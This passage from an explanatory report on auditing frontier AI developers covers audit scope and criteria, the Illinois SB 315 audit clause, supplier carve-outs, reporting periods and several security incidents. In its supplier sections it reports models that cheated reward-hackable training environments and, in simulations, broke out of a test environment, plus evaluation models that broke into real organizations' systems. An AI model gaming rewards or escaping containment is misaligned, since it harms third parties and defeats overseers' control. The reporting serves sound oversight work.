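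AIUC-1 is also a poor fit for a frontier developer as a whole. Besides itself, KPMG lists certified organizations such as Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, which sell AI products to other businesses. Company D could have a customer-service agent certified, but the certificate wouldn't cover how the company trains its large model or how its researchers use it.

AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited to audit against it. The first-quarter 2026 update modified 26 requirements, according to the unsigned guide. Readers of an AIUC-1 report therefore need to know which version the auditor used.

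### A developer's own framework

A frontier AI framework contains the developer's published rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. It is the most relevant of the four sets of criteria because it focuses on which capabilities would be too dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. The other three sets largely omit these questions. The framework is also the least objective set, because the company writes the rules it has to follow.

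Some of the rules are easy to check. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to review evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards. A practitioner can find out from minutes and emails whether the group did this before a given release. The capability thresholds are much harder to check. The framework places a model in its "High" category for biology if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Two competent teams could run identical tests and disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

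The company also decides how complete the criteria are. In that version, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to other policies. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but a practitioner who used the framework as criteria would no longer have looked at persuasion.

Company D could make its own framework easier to audit by rewriting the vague parts. Its first draft might contain this rule:

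> We will not release a model that provides significant assistance with biological weapons unless we have appropriate safeguards.

A practitioner could do little with "significant" and "appropriate". A better version would name the test, the passing score and the people who decide:

> Before each release, two outside teams will each spend 100 hours trying to get pathogen instructions past the filter. If either succeeds, the chief safety officer will delay the release until a repeat test produces no such instructions.

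The second rule could still be inadequate, because a determined attacker can spend more than 100 hours and the outside teams may not be very good. But any audit firm could check whether Company D followed the rule, and readers could see what the company had promised.

### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois law will require an audit centered on this kind of document. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The Act defines a large frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties relevant here begin on January 1, 2028.

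From that date, Section 10(a) obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework on catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The legislature chose these topics but let the company decide how to address them. For instance, Company D must have thresholds, but no clause prevents it from setting them so high that none of its models will ever reach them.

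Section 10(d) then requires the company to retain a third party every year for an independent audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those last two words limit the audit to Section 10, which contains several duties besides the framework:

- The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- It must publish a transparency report before or at the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
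- It must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with its own framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The ban on misleading statements could make the audit broader than it first appears. An auditor who took the clause literally would have to compare the company's blog posts and its executives' interviews with what staff knew. Audits of controls don't normally include this comparison, and auditors may well try to avoid it.

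Two important duties fall outside the audit because they are in other sections. Section 15 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state of Illinois within 72 hours, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Section 20 protects whistleblowers. The audit covers incidents indirectly, since the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. Company D's auditor would check whether staff followed the company's incident plan, but would have no duty to check whether they reported to the state on time unless the plan included the deadline.

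The Illinois audit is better read as excluding incident reporting, because Section 10(d), which creates the audit, expressly confines it to "this Section". Section 17, however, lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal regime instead, provided that regime requires audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, at least as strict as "those required by this Act". The drafter of that condition may have thought the Illinois audit covered incident reporting.

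Summaries of the law tend to omit this limit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that an outsider must audit developers' "compliance annually", and Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes auditors who assess "their compliance". A reader could easily take either phrase to mean compliance with the whole Act. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) goes much further, describing a law that forces companies to prove their most powerful systems safe before public release. Section 10 instead requires a published summary of risk assessments before release, and the yearly audit is not tied to any release.

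The auditor must be competent and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site or take no notes.

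The Act also calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. The attestation standards, which have their own section on compliance with laws and contracts, would fit better. The first auditors will have to decide which rules to use.

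The auditor's report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority. It must also describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest, list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. These requirements are far more specific than the White House accord, but the Act doesn't define "substantially" or specify a test period or level of assurance.

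Auditors have the most scope to criticize a company in the assessment of controls, because it isn't limited to whether the company followed its framework. An auditor could report that Company D followed its own rule on access to the weights but that the rule was too loose. The legislature set no benchmark for this assessment, so auditors would have to choose one, perhaps the Trust Services Criteria for security, and two firms could choose differently.

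Section 25 sets modest penalties for a large developer that fails to have the audit or breaks its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). As an awkward side effect, the rule gives companies a reason to promise little, because each added promise is another way to break the law. For a business with revenue above $500 million, the fine is probably a weaker reason to promise little than the embarrassment of a published report that lists its deviations.

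California's SB 813, on standards for outside verifiers, and AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors, focus on the auditors. These measures could keep incompetent firms out of the market, while Illinois leaves that screening largely to the developer that hires the auditor. But if the framework is weak, even a well-qualified auditor will still be reporting on compliance with that framework.

### Should developers write their own rules?

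The main complaint about developer-written criteria is that an auditor can truthfully certify that a company followed bad rules. The company can also change the rules when they become inconvenient. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders that its security standard for such models required it to stop. The change was public, and Anthropic may have been right that the earlier wording was unrealistic, but an auditor applying the new text would have found nothing wrong. Under the Illinois Act, a company could publish a change like this up to 30 days after making it.

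Some frameworks allow developers to loosen their own requirements. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as acknowledging the change publicly. If OpenAI met those conditions, it could lower its safeguards and remain in compliance.

One argument for letting developers write the rules is that they hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines SB 53, the 2025 California law that also requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks. Under that law, the companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The paper describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench policies that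 don't work if they act early and leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure is supposed to supply the evidence for better rules later.

Defenders also argue that fixed technical rules would soon be out of date, and the other criteria in this section support this. AIUC changed 26 requirements in a single quarter. The AICPA's criteria date from 2017, and its proposed AI guidance won't become mandatory until engagements that start at the end of 2027. If Illinois had written a list of hacking tests into SB 315 in July 2026, some of them might have been out of date for the newest models before the first audit.

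But this argument works better for tests than for limits. Evaluators need new ways, perhaps every few months, to find out whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The judgment that a company shouldn't release such a model without strong safeguards goes out of date much more slowly. A legislature could fix a few such limits and a minimum amount of outside testing, and let companies choose the methods, but Illinois fixed only the topics.

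Publication is supposed to make up for this by letting outsiders compare frameworks and criticize the weak ones. It works to some extent. For example, outside researchers quickly noticed Anthropic's change in 2025. But criticism may not lead a company to tighten its rules. Customers mostly choose a model for its price and abilities, and a developer in a close race may accept some bad press to release a model sooner.

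Even a review against weak rules has some value. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party check whether companies follow their frameworks, because outsiders have difficulty knowing this. They argue that such reviews would increase compliance and give assurance to people inside and outside the company. They also acknowledge that a reviewer with access to secrets is a security risk, that reviews are expensive, and that a bad result can damage a company's reputation. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so that a company could begin with a small review and expand it.

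Their proposal covers whether a company does what it promised. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers want verification to also cover how effective the company's practices are. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to independent verification, which is accurate as far as compliance goes. The Act addresses effectiveness mainly through the assessment of controls, for which it provides no criteria. A company that wanted to answer its critics could ask the practitioner for an opinion on compliance and ask specialists for a separate, published judgment on whether the framework is good enough.

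### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US government has tried company-written criteria before. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order against Facebook, which it had accused of deceiving users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy program with controls appropriate to its size and the sensitivity of its data. It also required an independent professional to assess the program after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years.

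Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls, and the most important assessment covered February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017. PwC concluded that throughout this period the controls had operated with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. Facebook's management had described the privacy program, selected the controls and made the assertion that PwC examined. That assertion referred to "Company-specific criteria".

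In December 2015, ten months into the period that PwC was assessing, Facebook learned from a Guardian report that Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had passed user data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Kogan had used a personality-quiz app to collect data on the people who installed it and on their friends, up to 87 million users by Facebook's later estimate. Facebook demanded that Kogan and the firm delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. It didn't notify the affected users until 2018, after newspapers had reported the story again in much more detail.

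The timing complicates any claim that PwC certified a program that had plainly failed. Kogan collected most of the data in 2014, before the period PwC's certification covered. Until the spring of 2015, Facebook's platform also let many apps collect information about users' friends, so the collection didn't necessarily break the platform's technical rules. But passing the data on did break Facebook's policy. If the relevant control was to demand deletion and get a written promise, it operated as designed. An auditor could have tested that control and found no exception without learning where the data was.

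The public record doesn't establish how much of the failure was due to the criteria and how much to PwC's testing. The order required controls "appropriate" to the sensitivity of the data, so PwC had some basis for objecting to weak ones. That makes the case more worrying for Illinois, where the auditor has no equivalent standard for judging a framework's content.

In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and negotiated a new order that requires the assessor to rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on what management asserts. This time the FTC also wrote some of the rules itself, including one that requires Facebook to cut off app developers who won't certify that they follow its policies or can't justify their need for particular user data.

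## Carve-outs: suppliers and customers whose controls were not tested

Even if a developer accepts a wide scope and strict criteria, its report can have large gaps, because other companies run many of the controls that keep its models safe. Company D's practitioner can find out which employees can copy the large model's weights. But the weights are on rented machines, and the practitioner has no right to enter the building or question the people who repair the disks. Accountants have two standard methods for handling such controls.

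### Which suppliers count

A subservice organization is a supplier whose own controls the examined company needs in order to meet the criteria. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* gives cloud providers, data centers and security monitoring firms as examples, and excludes law firms and office suppliers. One way to decide whether a supplier qualifies is to imagine its controls failing completely. If the cloud provider let strangers take its disks, Company D would fail a criterion about unauthorized access however careful its own staff were, but it would still pass if its printer paper supplier left a warehouse unlocked.

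Whether a supplier counts can depend on the criteria. The contractor that writes Company D's training examples might not count under the SOC 2 security criteria, because a bad example doesn't let anyone into the company's systems, but it clearly would under a criterion that nobody has tampered with the training data.

Management first decides which suppliers count as subservice organizations, and the decision can be difficult. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, provides an example. Its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) names one subservice organization, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts its testing platform. METR also lists Auth0 for managing identities and access, GitHub for source code and Datadog for alerts. An intruder who controlled Auth0 might be able to pose as a METR researcher, so a reader could argue that Auth0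 is a subservice organization too. METR and its auditor may have decided that METR's own controls would contain such a failure. Compass warns that companies sometimes overlook suppliers that qualify, which makes the system description misleading.

### The carve-out method

Under the carve-out method, the company names the subservice organization in the report and the practitioner leaves its controls untested.

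Management describes what the supplier does and what types of controls it expects the supplier to have. According to Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, management must also describe how it monitors the supplier. METR, for example, reviews AWS's SOC 2 report once a year and monitors the service in its daily work.

The practitioner then tests the company's own controls, including how it monitors its suppliers, so a carve-out doesn't excuse the company from that monitoring. If Company D claimed to review its cloud provider's report every year, the practitioner could ask for the notes from the last review and check whether anyone had followed up on the exceptions.

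The opinion covers only the company. METR's auditor writes that it has not evaluated the design or operation of the controls at AWS. The report includes what METR expects of AWS, but the auditor notes that METR's description "does not disclose the actual controls at the subservice organization".

The reader has to obtain the supplier's own report and check that it covers the right service and roughly the right dates. The reader should then compare the controls the company expects with the ones the supplier's auditor tested, and look for any tested controls that failed. Compass says that a reader may have to test the supplier directly if the supplier has no report. Few customers of an AI company have the staff or the contractual rights to do that.

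### The inclusive method

Under the inclusive method, the practitioner also examines the supplier. The description covers both companies and identifies which one runs each control. The supplier's management signs its own assertion, which appears in the report after the company's. It also signs a separate letter confirming what it has told the practitioner. The practitioner lists the tests of both companies in one results table, and the opinion covers both.

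This is much easier for the reader, who needs only one report for the controls it includes. It can be awkward for the company that commissioned the work, because it has to explain its supplier's failures to its customers.

A company can use different methods for different suppliers in the same report. Company D could include its data contractor and carve out its cloud provider.

### Why most companies choose the carve-out

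Most clients of the audit firm Schellman use the carve-out method, according to its *Which SOC Method Should You Use?* (2022). The main reason is that the inclusive method needs the supplier's consent. The supplier has to open its systems to its customer's auditor and sign statements it could later regret, and it gains little by doing so. Compass says that AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud will not take part in a customer's examination. The inclusive method also costs more and takes longer, because the practitioner has to schedule work at two companies. Schellman finds that the clients who choose it usually have a small supplier without a report of its own.

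The carve-out is also often the more sensible choice. If each of a large cloud provider's many thousands of customers sent auditors to the same data centers, the visits would create a security risk. AWS instead issues SOC 2 reports twice a year, each covering 12 months, and publishes a SOC 3 summary. A specialist team that tests one provider all year will probably do better work than Company D's auditor could on a short visit.

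This defense depends on the company disclosing the carve-out and on the other report existing. Schneider Downs lists an available SOC report among the circumstances that suit a carve-out. It also warns that when a supplier's services are extensive, leaving out its controls may make the report less useful. Both points apply to Company D, whose cloud provider has a good report but also runs every machine the company uses. A company can disclose a carve-out equally well when a small supplier has no report, but the reader then has nowhere to look for evidence about that supplier's controls.

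### Complementary controls and the word "if"

Complementary controls are controls that the practitioner doesn't test but assumes a supplier or customer operates. Company D might assume that its cloud provider destroys old disks and that its business customers keep their access keys secret.

METR lists two controls for AWS: physical security at the data centers and the destruction of hardware. METR also relies on AWS for storage, logging and managing permissions, so a cautious reader might have expected a longer list. Compass says these lists are underdeveloped in many SOC reports and that vague entries are hard to match against the supplier's own report. METR lists no controls for customers because it considers its own sufficient without theirs.

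The opinion is conditional on these assumptions. METR's auditor concludes that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments "if the subservice organization applied the complementary controls assumed in the design". The AICPA's *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination* is a template for reports that carve out a supplier and assume both kinds of complementary controls, so the practice is standard.

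If Company D's cloud provider sold its old disks without erasing them, the practitioner's opinion would still be correct, because it only described what would follow if the provider destroyed them. The reader has to find out whether the provider actually does so.

Customers can overlook their share of the work too. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, discovered that someone had misused its internal credentials. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that, according to Uber, an attacker used valid Fireworks credentials to read driver's license data from a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts never fired. A practitioner reporting on Fireworks would probably have treated alerts in a customer's environment as the customer's job. Uber would then have needed to notice that the report assigned it this job and test the alerts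 itself.

### When management answers for everyone

Another AICPA examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, treats suppliers differently. It covers an organization's whole program for managing cybersecurity risk, although management can narrow it to one business unit or system. Any organization can undergo the examination, and the report is suitable for the general public.

According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, management in this examination is responsible for all the controls in the program, including those a third party performs, and must address all of them in its description. Company D's management would have to assert that the program's controls were effective, including those its cloud provider runs, and couldn't make that assertion conditional on the provider doing its job.

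The practitioner probably still wouldn't inspect the provider's data centers. Management would need some basis for its claim, most likely the provider's SOC 2 report and management's own monitoring. But management, rather than the reader, would have to collect that evidence and decide whether it was good enough. This seems fairer, because an AI developer can negotiate with its suppliers and demand documents from them, while a state official or a member of the public can't.

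The format covers cybersecurity, so it wouldn't show whether Company D tests its models properly, but a practitioner could apply the same principle to a developer's safety framework. The Illinois audit may already work this way, because the Act places the duties on the developer. If Company D promises in its framework to protect unreleased weights, it has to keep that promise on rented machines as well as on its own.

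### Clouds, data contractors, evaluators and resellers

**Cloud and data-center operators** protect the weights from physical theft, from the operator's own staff and from other customers on the same machines. Separate reports cover these operators, and some are public, including AWS's summary and Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* report for Azure. A developer may use several providers. According to ConductAtlas's reading of Anthropic's list of data processors, Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft all process data for Anthropic's products, so anyone tracing customer data through Anthropic's suppliers would need at least three reports.

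**Data and training-environment contractors** affect how the model behaves. Developers train models partly by giving them tasks in simulated environments and rewarding success. If a task is badly built, the model can earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that defective training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. During a freeze of about a month starting in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems.

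A developer that buys environments therefore depends on the seller's quality control. The seller could obtain a SOC 2 report, but it would mostly show whether the seller keeps files confidential. A practitioner would need new criteria to report on whether a model could cheat at the tasks. Until those criteria exist, Company D should test what it buys, and its practitioner can examine those tests as part of Company D's own controls.

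**Outside evaluators** handle models before release, often with the usual safeguards switched off, so their controls determine whether a dangerous model stays inside its test environment. METR may hold sensitive material, including keys to unreleased models and information about how developers build and train them (METR, 2026). An evaluator can obtain a report on its security, as METR did.

METR's experience also shows how little such a report may cover. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key from a METR researcher's personal cloud server and used about $600,000 worth of credits. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR's SOC 2 report covered its production testing platform and excluded developers' own test areas. Because it was a Type 1 report, the auditor had not tested whether the controls worked. A developer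 that carved out METR and referred readers to this report would have given them an accurate document that didn't cover the personal server.

Cloud resellers control who uses the model and whether anyone notices misuse. If a reseller switches off Company D's filter for pathogen questions, the filter's excellent results on Company D's own website don't apply to the reseller's customers. Most large resellers have SOC 2 reports, but the usual security criteria don't require a reseller to keep another company's safety filter running. Company D would have to write that duty into the contract and ask for evidence.

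**Users of published weights** are the hardest case because they decide whether Company D's smaller model keeps its safety training. No separate report could cover them all, since most are unknown and none has agreed to an examination. Company D could list "users will not remove the safeguards" as a complementary control, but its practitioner should object because there is no reason to expect everyone to comply.

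### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study activity on its developer website. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), the attacker started with a fraudulent text message and exported data that included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI users. OpenAI says in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that this "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems" and that no conversations, passwords or access keys were exposed. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers.

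Mixpanel's control against fraudulent messages failed. OpenAI's auditor wouldn't have tested that control whether OpenAI had carved Mixpanel out as a subservice organization or treated it as an ordinary vendor. An analytics company could fall into either group. If Mixpanel was treated as an ordinary vendor, readers of the auditor's report might not have seen its name.

OpenAI had relevant controls of its own, such as deciding what data to send to Mixpanel and whether to include names and email addresses. An auditor could have examined those decisions under either classification. OpenAI's statement is accurate about whose systems the attacker entered, but users had given their details to OpenAI, and most had probably never heard of Mixpanel.

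### From LiteLLM to Mythos

A more serious chain of failures began in March 2026, when hackers planted code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and keys, and it spread widely before it was removed a few hours after its discovery. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was one of thousands of companies affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). An extortion group claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

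Part of the failure was two steps away from the developers, in LiteLLM, a free library that Mercor used. A carve-out of Mercor would have excluded its controls, including any check on new versions of libraries. Even an inclusive report on Mercor might not have covered how LiteLLM's makers protected their code, since few companies would think to list a free library as a subservice organization. The practitioner could still have tested whether Mercor waited a day or two before installing updates, a delay that might have been enough in this case.

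The stolen information then helped outsiders reach one of Anthropic's restricted models. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Members of a private online forum began using it the same day. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group found the model by combining that person's credentials with details from the Mercor breach (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). Those details concerned Anthropic's past practices and let the group guess where the model was (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, 2026). This account comes from Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's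 environment, and said it had no sign that the activity went further.

If that account is right, a carve-out would have excluded the supplier's environment but not all of the controls that failed. Anthropic presumably controlled which contractor accounts could open the model and how easy its location was to guess. A practitioner examining Anthropic could have tested both if the scope included a model in limited release.

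### One evaluator, three developers

Several of the accidents behind the current calls for audits happened at Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI models, and they show what can happen when a developer relies on a supplier's control without checking it. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, and the models' instructions said they did, but Irregular's machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed until July. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website from the same testing environment, and Meta also confirmed an incident.

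Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In attestation terms, the developer assumed a complementary control that the supplier wasn't operating. If each of the three developers had carved Irregular out of a report on its safety testing, all three practitioners could have given clean opinions that relied on the same untested assumption. Irregular declined to go into details when asked whether other clients had the same problem, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

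A carve-out would have excluded the setting that left the machines online, but Anthropic acknowledges that it could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or watching the test logs live. Those checks would have been Anthropic's own monitoring controls, which a practitioner would still test.

Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, including blocking internet access by default, verifying the configuration before each evaluation and monitoring runs in real time. The list would work well as a set of complementary controls because it is specific enough to test. Anthropic has also promised more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers, which could naturally include an independent test of whether they follow the list.

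### Company D's carve-out paragraph

Suppose that Company D chooses the broad scope its board committee wanted and hires an outside firm to test its models before release. Its practitioner might write:

> Company D relies on a cloud provider to store and run its models, a contractor to write and grade training data, a testing firm to look for dangerous capabilities, and a reseller to offer the large model to business customers. We did not test these companies' controls. Our opinion assumes that the cloud provider keeps unauthorized people, including its own staff, away from the weights; that the contractor checks its workers' answers for tampering; that the testing firm confirms before each test that the model cannot reach the internet; and that the reseller keeps Company D's filters running and protects its copy of the weights. The cloud provider has a SOC 2 report on security. We know of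 no independent report on the controls we assume the other three have. We make no assumption about people who download the smaller model, and our opinion does not cover what they do with it.

The real paragraph should name each company so that readers know whose reports to ask for. The sentences about which reports exist go beyond what METR's auditor wrote about AWS. They are probably the most useful part, because they show readers that the opinion rests on three assumptions no independent practitioner has checked.

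Company D could reduce that number. The contractor and the testing firm are probably small and need Company D's business, so they might agree to the inclusive method. The cloud provider almost certainly wouldn't, but it already has a report.

### Following the weights

The board committee might now ask whether anyone has tested all the controls that protect the large model's weights. To answer, it has to locate every copy of the weights. There is one on the research cluster, one on the servers that handle customer requests and, if the reseller runs the model on its own machines, one at the reseller.

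Company D's employees are the easiest part, because the practitioner can test their access directly. These tests cover both of Company D's copies under the broad scope, but nobody would test access to the research copy under the narrow scope. Cloud providers generally leave customers to decide who can open their storage, so the provider's auditor would assume that Company D had set the permissions properly.

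The provider's SOC 2 report should cover its buildings and staff, but the committee has to check that it includes the data center where the weights are stored. AWS adds new regions to its reports at the next available review cycle, so a developer that moved into a new region early could store weights there before any report covered it. If the provider rents space from a separate data-center operator and carves that operator out of its report, the committee needs another report that covers the operator.

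The committee will have the most trouble with the reseller, which Company D's practitioner has carved out. A thief who took the reseller's copy of the weights would have the same model as one who broke into Company D. The reseller has its own SOC 2 report, but its practitioner judged the controls against the reseller's commitments to its customers, such as keeping their prompts confidential. Company D is the reseller's supplier, not its customer, and the reseller's promise to protect the weights is in a private license agreement that the reseller's practitioner may never have read. The reseller's general security controls probably help, since locked server rooms protect everything inside them. But quite possibly nobody has tested how many of the reseller's engineers can copy the weights, or whether anyone would notice if one did.

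Company D could fix this when it next negotiates the contract. It could require the reseller to add protection of the weights to the commitments its own practitioner examines, or to let Company D's practitioner test those few controls under the inclusive method.

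## The date or period the report covers

Both of Company D's draft scope sentences cover January 1 to June 30, 2027. If an engineer switched off the monitoring on July 1, the practitioner's opinion would not be wrong as a result, and a customer who read it in October would have no way of finding out that the monitoring was switched off. The dates therefore need as much care as the list of systems, especially at a company whose main product changes every few months.

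### One control, on one date and over nine months

Suppose Company D bars researchers from using a newly trained model in their work until the chief safety officer has read its test results and approved it. The access system enforces this rule by blocking access to any model that has no approval on file.

For a Type 1 report, the practitioner picks a date, say March 31, and assesses whether the rule would prevent unapproved use if everyone followed it. This includes checking details such as whether the rule applies to a partly trained model and whether an administrator can bypass the access system. The practitioner then looks at the system's settings on that date and follows one recent model through the process to confirm that the rule has been put into practice.

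None of this proves that anyone followed the rule on April 1. For a Type 2 report covering January 1 to September 30, the practitioner needs a list of every model that staff used internally during those nine months. The research cluster's logs are a better source for this list than the approval file, which omits any model that nobody approved. For each model selected, the practitioner compares the time of approval with the time of first use, and reads enough of the file to confirm that the officer had the test results when approving it. If researchers began using a model in the morning and the officer approved it that afternoon, that is an exception.

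A Type 2 report takes more work, and changes during the period add to it. If Company D decided in May to let deputies approve models, the practitioner would have to test the old control up to May and the new one after it. The contents list of an AICPA guide, on the website of the bookseller World of Books, has a heading for this problem, "Testing Superseded Controls".

Companies often get a Type 1 report first because it is quicker. Some also use one as a "reset" after an event such as a merger has changed their controls, according to *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* by the American accounting firm Wolf & Company. A developer that had just rebuilt its monitoring after an accident would have the same reason to get one. The firm advises readers to ask why a company chose Type 1 and whether it plans a Type 2 report later.

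### How long the period should be

The AICPA sets no precise minimum period for a Type 2 report. Schneider Downs' *What are a few of the most common misconceptions about SOC 2* notes that a one-month report is possible in theory. It adds that a reputable firm willing to sign one may be hard to find, because one or two months probably can't provide enough evidence for reasonable assurance. A quarterly control might not operate at all in that time.

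Most periods last 12 months, though Wolf & Company gives a range of six to 18. Schneider Downs' *What should you consider when determining SOC report testing period* warns that a report covering less than six months may not be meaningful to its readers, but accepts a shorter period for a company's first report or after the company changes the system or the scope.

Linford & Company, an audit firm, recommends the period that overlaps most with customers' financial years, because the usual readers are the customers' auditors. That makes sense for a payroll service, but most readers of an AI safety report don't care about financial years. A more natural period for them would run from the start of a model's training until a few months after its release. Company D could choose such a period, but it could also choose a quiet one. If it plans a rushed launch in October, it could end the period on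 September 30 and leave out the weeks when managers are most tempted to skip a step.

These conventions also give a rough idea of when the signatories of the White House accord could have reports. The signatories are due to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. If the auditors use those standards as criteria, a six-month period can't sensibly begin before February, so it would end in July at the earliest. If the practitioner then takes a month or two to finish, the first Type 2 reports would arrive around September 2027, a year after the signing. A Type 1 report could be ready in the spring, so some companies will probably start with one.

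### After the period ends

The practitioner signs the report after the period ends. Company D's period might end on September 30 and its report be dated November 20. American attestation standards require the practitioner to ask management about events between those two dates that could significantly affect the subject. Suppose a researcher uses an unapproved model in October through a loophole in the control. If an administrator created the loophole in October, the control may still have worked through September, but if it dates from June, the practitioner has more testing to do before signing. After the report is issued, the practitioner has no duty to keep looking for such events but can't ignore a later discovery that would have changed the opinion.

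Customers may still be reading the report the following spring. Companies often cover the gap with a bridge letter, a short statement signed by management that the controls haven't changed significantly since the period ended. The auditor neither checks nor endorses it. Foster-Key and Behl, in *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods*, give the example of a SOC 2 report that runs from October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025, with a letter for the last three months of 2025. They know of no formal limit on length, but say that an auditor generally wouldn't want to rely on a letter covering more than three months. One of their clients expected the audit firm to write the letter, and they had to explain that only management could.

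Foster-Key and Behl also say that a company shouldn't use a bridge letter after significant changes to its controls. It could commission an interim report or bring the next audit forward. At a frontier developer, this rule misses the most important change. Company D could start using a far more capable model in November with the same approval rule, the same access system and the same monitoring. Management could then honestly write that the controls had not changed, although nobody knows whether they are adequate for the new model. A more useful letter would mention the model:

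> Our controls over the internal use of models did not change significantly between October 1 and December 31, 2027. During that time our researchers began using a new model. Our auditor has not examined the new model or tested whether our existing controls are adequate for it.

Suppliers create gaps too, because their reports rarely cover the same months as the customer's. Linford & Company describes a common case in which the supplier's report covers nine months of the customer's year and leaves three uncovered. Company D could have a longer gap with its reseller, whose controls its practitioner has carved out. If the reseller's latest report ends on March 31, it covers only three of Company D's nine months. A bridge letter might cover April to June, though only on the reseller's word, and nothing would cover July to September until the reseller's next report came out in the middle of 2028.

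### What a clean sample shows

Practitioners usually test only some of the occasions on which a control operated during the period. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* describes random sampling across the period as what Type 2 testing adds. A common sample size is 25, and a reader can use simple arithmetic to work out how much can be concluded from it.

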